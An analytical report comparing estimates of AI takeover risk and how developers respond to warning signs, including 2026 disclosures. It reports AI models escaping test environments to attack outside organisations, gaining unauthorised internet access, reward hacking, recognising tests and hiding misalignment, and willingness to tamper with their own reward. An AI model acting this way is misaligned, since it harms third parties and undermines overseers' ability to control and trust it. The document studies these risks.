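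The gap between 7% and 75% is therefore a poor measure of what developers could achieve by behaving better on their own. Comparing Plans C and D would be a better measure, since a company could have the same lead in both, and the main difference would be whether its leadership cares or only a small team does. Greenblatt thinks people should focus mostly on those two plans and stresses the role of company leaders and staff.

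### Ten people in a careless company

Plan D resembles a situation that Shlegeris (2025) described in more detail in *Ten people on the inside*, drawing on conversations with Greenblatt. Ten employees of an AI company are seriously worried about misalignment, while the rest of the company only claims to care about it. Shlegeris imagines the ten with about 3% of the company's computing power and very little influence. They can introduce safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate these employees than to fire them. Each measure has to use few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or the company will drop it.

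He thinks ten people like this could reduce the risk substantially. Several commenters thought he was too hopeful. Shah replied that almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, because even getting information in a large company means bothering people. He later acknowledged that the team could check records of the company's own AI use after the fact. He also thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic than 3%, though he believed useful safety work was possible even with the smaller share.

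Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team before withdrawing the offer. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Others pointed out that the company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most dangerous project into a small secret group. One defender of the scenario conceded that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, and several people agreed that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little.

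The dispute shows that a single plan can cover very different cases. A well-chosen team with 3% of the computing power and a random team with 0.3% both fit the description of Plan D, though the random team might do hardly better than Plan E. Any single risk figure for Plan D has to average over such cases, so two forecasters could disagree about it just because they imagined different teams.

Shlegeris also distinguishes a world where one irresponsible company leads from a world where several companies are about equally advanced and some are irresponsible. The five plans fit the first world more easily. If one company's leadership follows Plan C while an equally capable rival has only a small worried team, the world fits both plans at once. A weighted average needs a rule for such cases, such as classifying the world by its least careful leading company.

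It also needs a rule for classifying worlds that switch plans. The 2026 supplement advises a company in Plan C to use its AI systems to help bring about Plan A or B, by demonstrating the dangers to governments and by building technology that could verify an international agreement. A world might also spend two years in Plan D and then enter Plan B after a frightening incident. One reasonable rule is to classify a world by the plan in force when AI systems first become able to take over, but a forecaster who used today's plan instead would need different probabilities and risks.

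### Visible misalignment and the chance of each plan

In the 2026 scenario, the American government acts because a series of alarming developments convinces it that events are out of control. Astral Codex Ten calls them "Mythos moments", after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis. Political will probably does depend on visible danger in roughly this way. If so, the chance of reaching Plan A is connected to how hard alignment is, which affects what the 7% means.

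Imagine that alignment is hard in half of all possible worlds, where the risk of takeover would be 12% under Plan A and 90% under Plan E. In the other half it is easy, and the figures would be 2% and 60%. If a lottery decided which plan each world followed, the average risk would be 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, matching Greenblatt's figures. But crises and politics decide it, and they might work in either direction:

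| How the plan depends on the difficulty of alignment | Risk in worlds that follow Plan A | Risk in worlds that follow Plan E |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 7% | 75% |
| Hard worlds have more visible incidents, so 75% of Plan A worlds are hard and 75% of Plan E worlds are easy | 9.5% | 67.5% |
| In hard worlds AI systems hide their aims, so 75% of Plan A worlds are easy and 75% of Plan E worlds are hard | 4.5% | 82.5% |

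If the danger is visible, governments tend to act where action is most needed, which narrows the gap between the plans. The gap widens if dangerous systems are good at hiding the danger, as Cotra and Carlsmith fear, because Plan A is then least likely where it is most needed.

The row with no connection shows how much good Plan A would do, but an overall estimate would have to use one of the other rows. With these invented numbers, the difference is only a few percentage points for Plan A and larger for Plan E.

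### How much can effort achieve?

Nobody has data on a ten-year international slowdown of AI, so the 7% has to be a judgement. It depends on the view that existing kinds of safety research would work much better with more time and care. Transformer reports Greenblatt's reservation that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Plan A partly avoids this problem by keeping AI near the level of the best human experts for years. Monitoring and secure data centres might still contain systems at that level, though Astral Codex Ten accepts that they would not contain a superintelligence. Some of the benefit of effort in Greenblatt's estimates probably comes from keeping AI longer in the range where existing methods work.

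People who don't share this view of the technology expect effort to matter less. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter gave a 98% chance of extinction, or at least the loss of any real human control, if the major companies continue roughly as they have been. The commenter thought that complicated regulation would do little to lower that risk if the research were allowed to continue. Plan A restricts large data centres but requires researchers to publish their ideas, so somebody might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. This commenter would put the risk at a high and fairly similar level under Plans A and E.

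Another participant replied that Plan A does include serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the scenario's creators added that banning publication would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims, but was open to stricter measures if the political will appeared. The commenter admitted to only skimming the scenario, which weakens the criticism of its details, but the worry about efficient algorithms is still reasonable. The scenario's creators say an alternative called Plan S, which one participant described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years, might even be better than Plan A.

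The many safeguards that ten years of work might produce could also fail together. If three safeguards each fail half the time, independently of one another, all three fail in one case out of eight. If they fail for the same reason, such as the system always recognising a test, all three fail in half of the cases. Two people who both put the risk under Plan E at 75% could therefore disagree about Plan A. Someone who thinks safeguards mostly fail independently could accept Greenblatt's 7%, while someone who thinks they share a weakness might say 30% or 40%.

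## A separate step for correction: Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5%

Greenblatt estimated the risk separately for each level of effort. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written before *Scheming AIs*, instead made developers' conduct part of a single argument with six premises. Together, the premises lead to an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%.

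Carlsmith's premises are about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | What it claims | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
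| Feasibility | By 2070, people can build APS systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
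| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is an overall estimate because it averages over what developers might do, but it covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He also calls the figure unstable, and optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises give estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

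The 2022 note gives no new probabilities for the premises. Even if Carlsmith had become certain of both feasibility and incentives but left his other probabilities unchanged, the product would have risen only to 9.9%. To get past 10%, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or given more weight to scenarios outside the argument.

### Where developers' conduct enters

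Developers affect even the premise about alignment difficulty, in two ways. They can limit what a system can do, monitor it, and keep it out of situations likely to make it misbehave, so the same system could be safe at one company and dangerous at another. They also decide how hard to look for faults, and a system with a known fault is less attractive to deploy. Carlsmith goes no higher than 40% partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system actively hides them. He also expects regulation, liability and fear for their own safety to deter developers from risky releases.

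Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that nobody would deploy a dangerous system. If engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than crash every day. Failure is also expensive, as the 737 MAX crashes were for Boeing, which lost about $20 billion in direct costs. But a company that deploys a risky AI system keeps the profit while everyone else bears most of the risk, and competition may push it to deploy. The number of organisations able to build such systems will also probably grow. If eight of them each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a dangerous one, there would be a 57% chance that at least one did.

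Carlsmith's main worry is that the systems will be so useful that people will struggle not to use them, even when they know the danger. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and keeping them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or win somebody an election. People would find it harder and harder not to use them, even knowing that the chimpanzees would take power if they got the chance.

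Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power and preventing it from succeeding. Correction affects two of his premises. The first is that high-impact failures, which cause a trillion dollars of damage, will happen. He leaves a 35% chance that they won't, partly because he expects plenty of warning signs beforehand, so the premise is true only if people fail to respond adequately to those signs. The second, disempowerment, covers what happens after the damage. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the loss of all human power, and he thinks the world might still respond effectively at that point.

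### Three reasons why warnings may not be enough

Weak AI systems are easier to correct than strong ones and worse at predicting when they will be caught. Carlsmith therefore thinks that, if alignment really is a problem, people will probably see early systems lie, break out of contained environments or gain access to resources without permission. He says such signs should alarm everyone, and that it is better to get them early, while the systems are easy to control and there is time to study them. But he gives three reasons for not relying on these signs.

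After a warning, researchers may pay more attention to alignment and still find no solution, or find one that changes only the behaviour they can see. For example, a developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies people would detect. This resembles Cotra's worry that penalties select for patience.

Warnings may also become rarer as systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A more capable system is better at working out what people want to see and what misbehaviour they would notice. Developers could then conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems had come from a lack of intelligence. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that the period of obvious misbehaviour might be very short or never happen. A system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it shouldn't get caught seeking it, even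 if AI as a whole is improving gradually.

Finally, some developers may continue even though everyone knows existing methods are inadequate. They may think the risk is lower than others do, or accept more risk for profit or power. Once these developers deploy their systems, more cautious ones come under pressure to do the same. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. He concedes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source, which would presumably make it easier to act on.

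Only the last of these reasons is mainly about developers' willingness to act. Even a perfectly conscientious company could fail to find a solution, or could see no warnings because its systems had become good at hiding them. More careful developers would spend longer looking, which would reduce these risks but not remove them.

Carlsmith thinks correction is possible. A frightening incident could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, including bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. Nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and societies have mostly refused to clone people. He expects correction to be harder with AI if safe methods make systems more expensive or less capable, because careful developers would fall behind careless ones.

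### Would people plough ahead?

Ben Garfinkel, whose arguments Carlsmith discusses repeatedly, is more optimistic about warnings. In the Future of Humanity Institute's 2020 interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he describes AI progress as gradual, with systems able to do a few more human tasks each year. He argues that if progress stays gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and "presumably or hopefully" wouldn't keep building systems that fail in horrible and confusing ways.

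Garfinkel explained part of this reasoning in his review of Carlsmith's report, published as Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. A helpful assistant behaves very differently from a system that can conquer the world. To lead from one to the other, it seems training would have to pass through a lot of intermediate behaviour, like clumsy attempts to seize power and minor acts of violence or manipulation. People would have to reward this behaviour repeatedly without seeing what was wrong with it. Garfinkel grants that they might miss it if the system tested its ideas in its internal planning instead of in the world.

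Carlsmith replied that he worries less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour with bad motives. A scheming system need not go through a stage of clumsy, visible misbehaviour. The two men therefore disagree even if progress is gradual, because Garfinkel's argument requires failures to stay visible as systems improve, and slow progress doesn't guarantee this. Slow progress does help in other ways, and Carlsmith says he is more optimistic about people noticing and coordinating if they lose power little by little.

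Garfinkel's probabilities for correction are also closer to Carlsmith's than this argument suggests. He gives 50% for high-impact failures and 30% for disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. If Carlsmith adopted both of Garfinkel's figures, his total would fall from 5.1% to 3.0%. If he instead adopted only Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty, it would fall to 1.9%. Garfinkel, whose own total is 0.4%, says alignment difficulty is probably their most important disagreement.

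In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a second reviewer, Aschenbrenner (2021), disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about correction and about whether losing power would be a catastrophe. He gave 20% for disempowerment and 50% for catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 40% and 95%. He thinks societies are far too cautious about new technology and will take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that go wrong. For example, regulators paused a COVID vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, although he thinks these trials could have brought vaccines six months sooner and given a country that ran them a big advantage.

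The vaccine trials are a good example because all the governments were cautious even though many were competing. But those governments were declining to take a new risk, whereas a government that bans advanced AI after a warning may have to close an industry that already makes a lot of money. Carlsmith accepts that people are often cautious, but cites gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, as a case where they weren't.

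Aschenbrenner imagines a frightening incident leading to a moratorium, during which people use narrower AI systems to solve alignment. Carlsmith doubts that many incidents would have the right severity. The AI system would have to be capable enough to scare the world into banning a powerful and profitable industry, but not enough to succeed. He calls this a potentially "narrow band". A series of smaller incidents might have the same effect, though developers could more easily explain each one away.

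### A shutdown after a near miss

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe and multiplies the chances that each one fails. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes the figures in a reply.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if everything above it has failed | Chance that it fails |
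|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The product of the last column is 2.6%, and Bentham's Bulldog regards even this as an insane risk. He expects AI systems to do something dramatic, like a failed bid for power, before they are capable of winning. He mentions the retreat from nuclear energy after Chernobyl as a precedent for the shutdown.

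Several things have to go right for the shutdown to work. In a paraphrase that Bentham's Bulldog accepted as accurate, Harms describes a scenario in which people catch the AI systems being scary, ban them worldwide, and slow development down until they have solved alignment. If catching them, agreeing on a ban, keeping it in force and solving alignment count as four steps, each would need about an 88% chance of success for the shutdown to have a 60% chance of working. Someone who thought each step was quite likely, at 75%, would give the shutdown only a 32% chance.

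Harms also accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for a way of making almost anything look improbable. An author splits an event into many stages and gives each a middling probability, but when judging the later stages, doesn't change their view of the world enough to reflect the earlier ones having gone badly. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he judged each safeguard on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

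This is particularly hard to do for the shutdown step. According to Harms's paraphrase, the step about better methods requires developers to choose to use them. In some of the worlds where that step fails, it fails because developers are careless, and careless developers would also be less willing to shut their systems down. If the chance of a shutdown in the remaining worlds were 30% instead of 60%, the total would be 4.5%. Repeated failures might also alarm people and make a shutdown more likely, but Bentham's Bulldog would need a reason to think this effect was at least as strong as the effect of carelessness.

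In his report, Carlsmith himself warns about most of the same mistakes. He also checks his result with a version that has only three premises, and again gets about 5%.

### Taking the correction step out

If people never shut AI down, or if doing so never helps, the 40% in Bentham's Bulldog's calculation becomes 100%. His total is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 6.5%, which is two and a half times his original total, even though his views on the technology haven't changed.

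Even the 6.5% assumes some good conduct, because the 10% chance of never building superintelligence includes, as Harms points out, the possibility of a global ban. Without that 10%, the total is 7.2%. If developers also use nothing beyond ordinary training, the step about better methods drops out too, and the total is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Someone who quoted the 2.6% as a measure of the technology's danger would leave out most of the reasons it is so low.

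The same change to Carlsmith's argument raises disempowerment from 40% to 100%, and the total from 5.1% to 12.8%. This is an upper bound on the risk if people ignore the warnings that come after the damage. They might survive anyway, for example because the AI systems lack the infrastructure they need or get in one another's way. Correction can also fail when people do heed the warnings, so some of Carlsmith's 40% must come from worlds where people tried to fix the problem and couldn't. Let *h* be the chance that they heed the warnings, and let *d*₁ and *d*₀ be the chances of disempowerment if they do and if they don't. Then

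0.40 = *h* × *d*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *d*₀

Carlsmith gives none of these three quantities. If *h* is 50%, the possibilities include:

| Disempowerment if people heed the warnings (*d*₁) | Disempowerment if they ignore them (*d*₀) | Total risk if they ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 5.1% |

The more often correction fails even when people try, the less it matters whether they try. In the last row, trying makes no difference, so the total stays at 5.1% even if people ignore the warnings. To know what careful developers could achieve, a reader therefore needs Carlsmith's view of how often their efforts would work, which can't be worked out from the 40%.

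The 12.8% also leaves the high-impact failures premise at 65%, and part of the remaining 35% reflects people responding to earlier warnings. Setting that premise to 100% as well would raise the total to 19.8%. This bound is even looser, because the 35% also covers cases where the systems are too limited to cause high-impact failures.

Both totals rise by a factor of 2.5 because Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog both give the step I changed a 40% chance of going badly. But the steps differ. Carlsmith's comes after a trillion dollars of damage and includes any reason why AI systems might fail to take over, while Bentham's Bulldog's comes after a near miss and leaves the limits of AI to a separate step. We can compare them by combining all the steps after dangerous systems are in place, which gives a chance of disempowerment of 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%, for Carlsmith and 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%, for Bentham's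 Bulldog. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Bentham's Bulldog is no more hopeful than Carlsmith about what happens after alignment fails. His total is lower because he thinks alignment is much more likely to succeed.

An estimate can include correction without a separate step for it. In the three-premise version, Carlsmith gives a 20% probability to the last premise, that deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity, and this already allows for whatever people do to stop them. But a forecaster who only multiplies the chance that AI is misaligned by the chance that it would be able to defeat humanity gets the same answer as one who includes a correction step that always fails. That forecaster has assumed that people will ignore every warning or that heeding them will be useless, and a reader could easily mistake the result for a purely technical estimate.

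## What developers did when warned in 2025 and 2026

The estimates differ on what companies do after a warning sign. Cotra, for example, assumes that they penalise the behaviour and carry on, while Shah expects researchers to repair the fault. There were few real cases to check these guesses against when they were made, but there are more now because four leading American developers disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

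According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI made its announcement on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. In each case the models were being tested on their hacking ability. The incidents count as warning signs because the models attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

These episodes were not the most alarming kind of warning sign. When Anthropic later assessed its own incidents in detail, it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight. So the episodes are fairly good evidence of how companies respond to reckless models, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a model they caught planning a takeover.

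### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first stopped every job on its research systems that ran a frontier model and could execute code or reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the jobs one by one and restarted those they judged safe. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

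The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began when the company announced the attack, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the beginning of September.

OpenAI used the time mainly to improve containment and monitoring. Before the attack it had monitored the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company says its security work brought "great cost and delays" to research.

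A company making a naive safety effort probably wouldn't accept such drawbacks. But some of the new measures are fairly basic, like keeping untrusted code away from the internet, and it is a little surprising that OpenAI didn't already apply them everywhere.

A second warning that summer was about capability. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, because its hacking ability might reach the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient. Two days later it began releasing the model, initially to a limited set of organisations, according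 to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI roughly followed the framework's rule of halting development of a Critical model until safeguards are in place, although some Astra training continued under stricter controls while the company was deciding on the rating. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it did so less than four weeks after it first raised the alarm. Astra came out of the largest training run in the company's history, so the pause had not ended scaling.

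OpenAI also trained Astra to stay within its authority, then tested it on tasks modelled on the July attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra may have passed because it recognised the tests, as in Cotra's story. A smaller problem is that a limited number of tests can miss rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests, and people will use Astra far more than 100 times.

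### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again about three weeks after the large run restarted. A research model had gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) connects the pause with a further disclosure that OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

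OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

The first round of repairs had clearly been incomplete, since a model got out again within weeks. The company then paused a second time instead of explaining the new incident away, so the incomplete repairs don't show that it was indifferent. The two pauses stopped training of the newest models for about 25 days in total. If that were the only effect, a model that would otherwise take a year to build would arrive less than a month late.

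Outsiders have only partly checked the repairs. On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

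During the September pause OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of a company holding back a product because of what the model was inclined to do, rather than how people might misuse it. In July OpenAI had described a similar trait in a new model, which often kept trying where its predecessors would have stopped and returned to the user.

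OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the delay, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The important question for Shah's prediction is whether OpenAI had found out why the earlier model overstepped its authority, or had only trained the next one until it scored better.

### What Anthropic did before and after its incidents

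Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several problems that the company had dealt with before the public heard of any of them. The earliest involved Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025 that tended to "reward hack", meaning that it found ways to earn reward without doing the task. Anthropic noticed this only late in training and has been building tools to monitor such behaviour since then.

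In February 2026 staff saw signs of reward hacking in another model, Mythos Preview. They discarded three days of training, went back to a version that had not yet learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments (the tasks and scoring rules) that had taught it. Unlike the model that Magma penalises in Cotra's story, a model restored from an earlier version has never received a penalty, so it hasn't learned to avoid getting caught. Restoring an earlier version only helps if the fault began during the discarded days of training.

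By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In some runs, it had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to conceal its thinking. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, which isn't the same as stopping training. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after repairing them.

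Anthropic's response to the July incidents was more like OpenAI's. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and closed its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of its reinforcement learning, though some environments were still closed. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, said this response seemed smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause.

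Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over time. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because an error had left the tests connected to the internet and the models had described their surroundings as simulated. In the later assessment, it concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation and had acted recklessly on that belief. It also admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits, and that it could not find a single root cause for the bias.

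The assessment included a simulation of the most serious incident. The model involved in that incident, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, though behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. It might still not reduce the total harm. If customers and researchers put the newer models in such situations three times as often, there would be about 90 harmful actions for every 80 before.

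Those newer models were already in production when Anthropic published the assessment. Shah predicted that researchers would understand a fault like this before releasing a stronger system. Anthropic fell short of that, but it came closer than Karnofsky's fictional companies do, because it had looked for a cause and identified a plausible one, flawed training environments.

To test that explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment supports one step in Cotra's argument, that a model which earns reward by cheating may learn to pursue reward at other people's expense. It also suggests that fixing the environments addresses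 at least one cause of the misbehavior.

But Cotra's argument would require removing every situation that rewards dishonesty, and Anthropic is well short of that. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty environments, and other faults went undetected.

### A six-week delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

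UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

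Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to research more capable ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes this as part of an effort to prevent recursive self-improvement. The wait is short, but none of the baselines in the published estimates includes a rule like it. It applies when copies of a model start to improve their own training, which is when events in Cotra's scenario speed up.

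*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because the company's share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, had already disclosed one of more than a month. The post also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of the Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

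thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a more basic objection. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. thezvi agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Someone with that view could accept that the delay was sincere and hardly change their estimate.

### Promises and conduct

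Companies' written commitments changed differently from their conduct. Axios reported that Anthropic's February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge Dickens mentions, which was to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong, quotes the new policy as requiring delay "as needed" until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the company has used up its lead. Under those terms, a company with no lead would have no duty to wait. This is close to Cotra's argument about competition, but a company has now adopted it as policy.

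Anthropic didn't make the change in response to a warning sign, so it doesn't show how the company responds to one. In the same month, the company discarded three days of training because it had found a fault, and nine months later it announced a delay that it said no incident had forced. A forecaster who relied on the old promise would have overestimated how strict the company's rules would be, and relying on the revised policy might have led them to underestimate how cautiously the company would act.

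In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic and several other companies agreed with President Trump to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory can abandon its promises as easily as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. Amodei has since argued that only a law can make companies comply widely.

### Which baseline each response fits

| Response | Main examples | How long it lasted | Closest baseline |
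|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the behaviour out and went on | Astra's training to respect limits; the Mythos Preview rollback | Three days of training lost in the rollback | Cotra's if the company only penalises what it sees, Shah's if it removes the cause |
| Paused and resumed | OpenAI's two pauses; Anthropic's riskier training environments | From 11 days to several weeks | Between Karnofsky's failure story and Greenblatt's Plan C |
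| Withheld a model | Mythos Preview; GPT-6.1 Astra | About four months; 50 days until the next version | Plan C |
| Loosened a commitment | Anthropic's February 2026 policy | Until the next revision | Cotra's racing forward; Dickens's current trajectory |

Anthropic appears in every row, and all of its entries date from 2026, so a forecaster can't simply assign each developer to one baseline. It is more useful to ask how a company responds to each kind of warning sign. Faults that staff found in training led to repairs, and intrusions into other organisations' systems led to pauses.

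Taken literally, Cotra's assumption of racing forward no longer describes OpenAI or Anthropic, because both have paused. Her argument can still hold if pauses are short, because a few weeks' delay only postpones when a model could win a conflict with people. A pause spent on containment lowers the chance that a model of any given ability would succeed. Most of the work during the 2026 pauses was on containment. If capabilities grow faster than containment improves, models' chances of success will rise again.

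The assumption of naive safety effort fits developers less well than it did in 2022. These companies pay for monitoring, move staff to safety work and look for the causes of misbehaviour, which goes beyond Magma's efforts. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. However, these episodes don't rule out that companies treat good behaviour on tests as the goal, as Magma does. OpenAI justified Astra's release partly by citing tests that Astra had passed.

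Whether withholding a model is the most cautious response depends on what the company does with it in the meantime. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would not release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Amodei later wrote that by holding the model back from February to June, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by techtrenches.dev. That is a large sacrifice, of the sort Greenblatt assumes under Plan C. But the danger with Mythos was mostly what customers might do with it. Withholding a scheming model from customers would not stop it from sabotaging research inside the company.

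Employees of both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models in-house or stopping the training of more advanced ones, according to Exame's summary of Axios interviews with more than two dozen people. Neither company had announced that it would take either step across its next generation of models.

The delays are also short compared with Plan C, in which a company spends a lead of two to nine months on misalignment. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead and a quarter of a six-month one. The companies are spending this time now, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen advise them to save most of it until AI systems can automate safety research.

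### Why the public record may mislead

Outsiders know only about the episodes that became public, and some of those nearly stayed private. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed the relevant records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, following an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU.

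The public also learns of pauses late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this as news.

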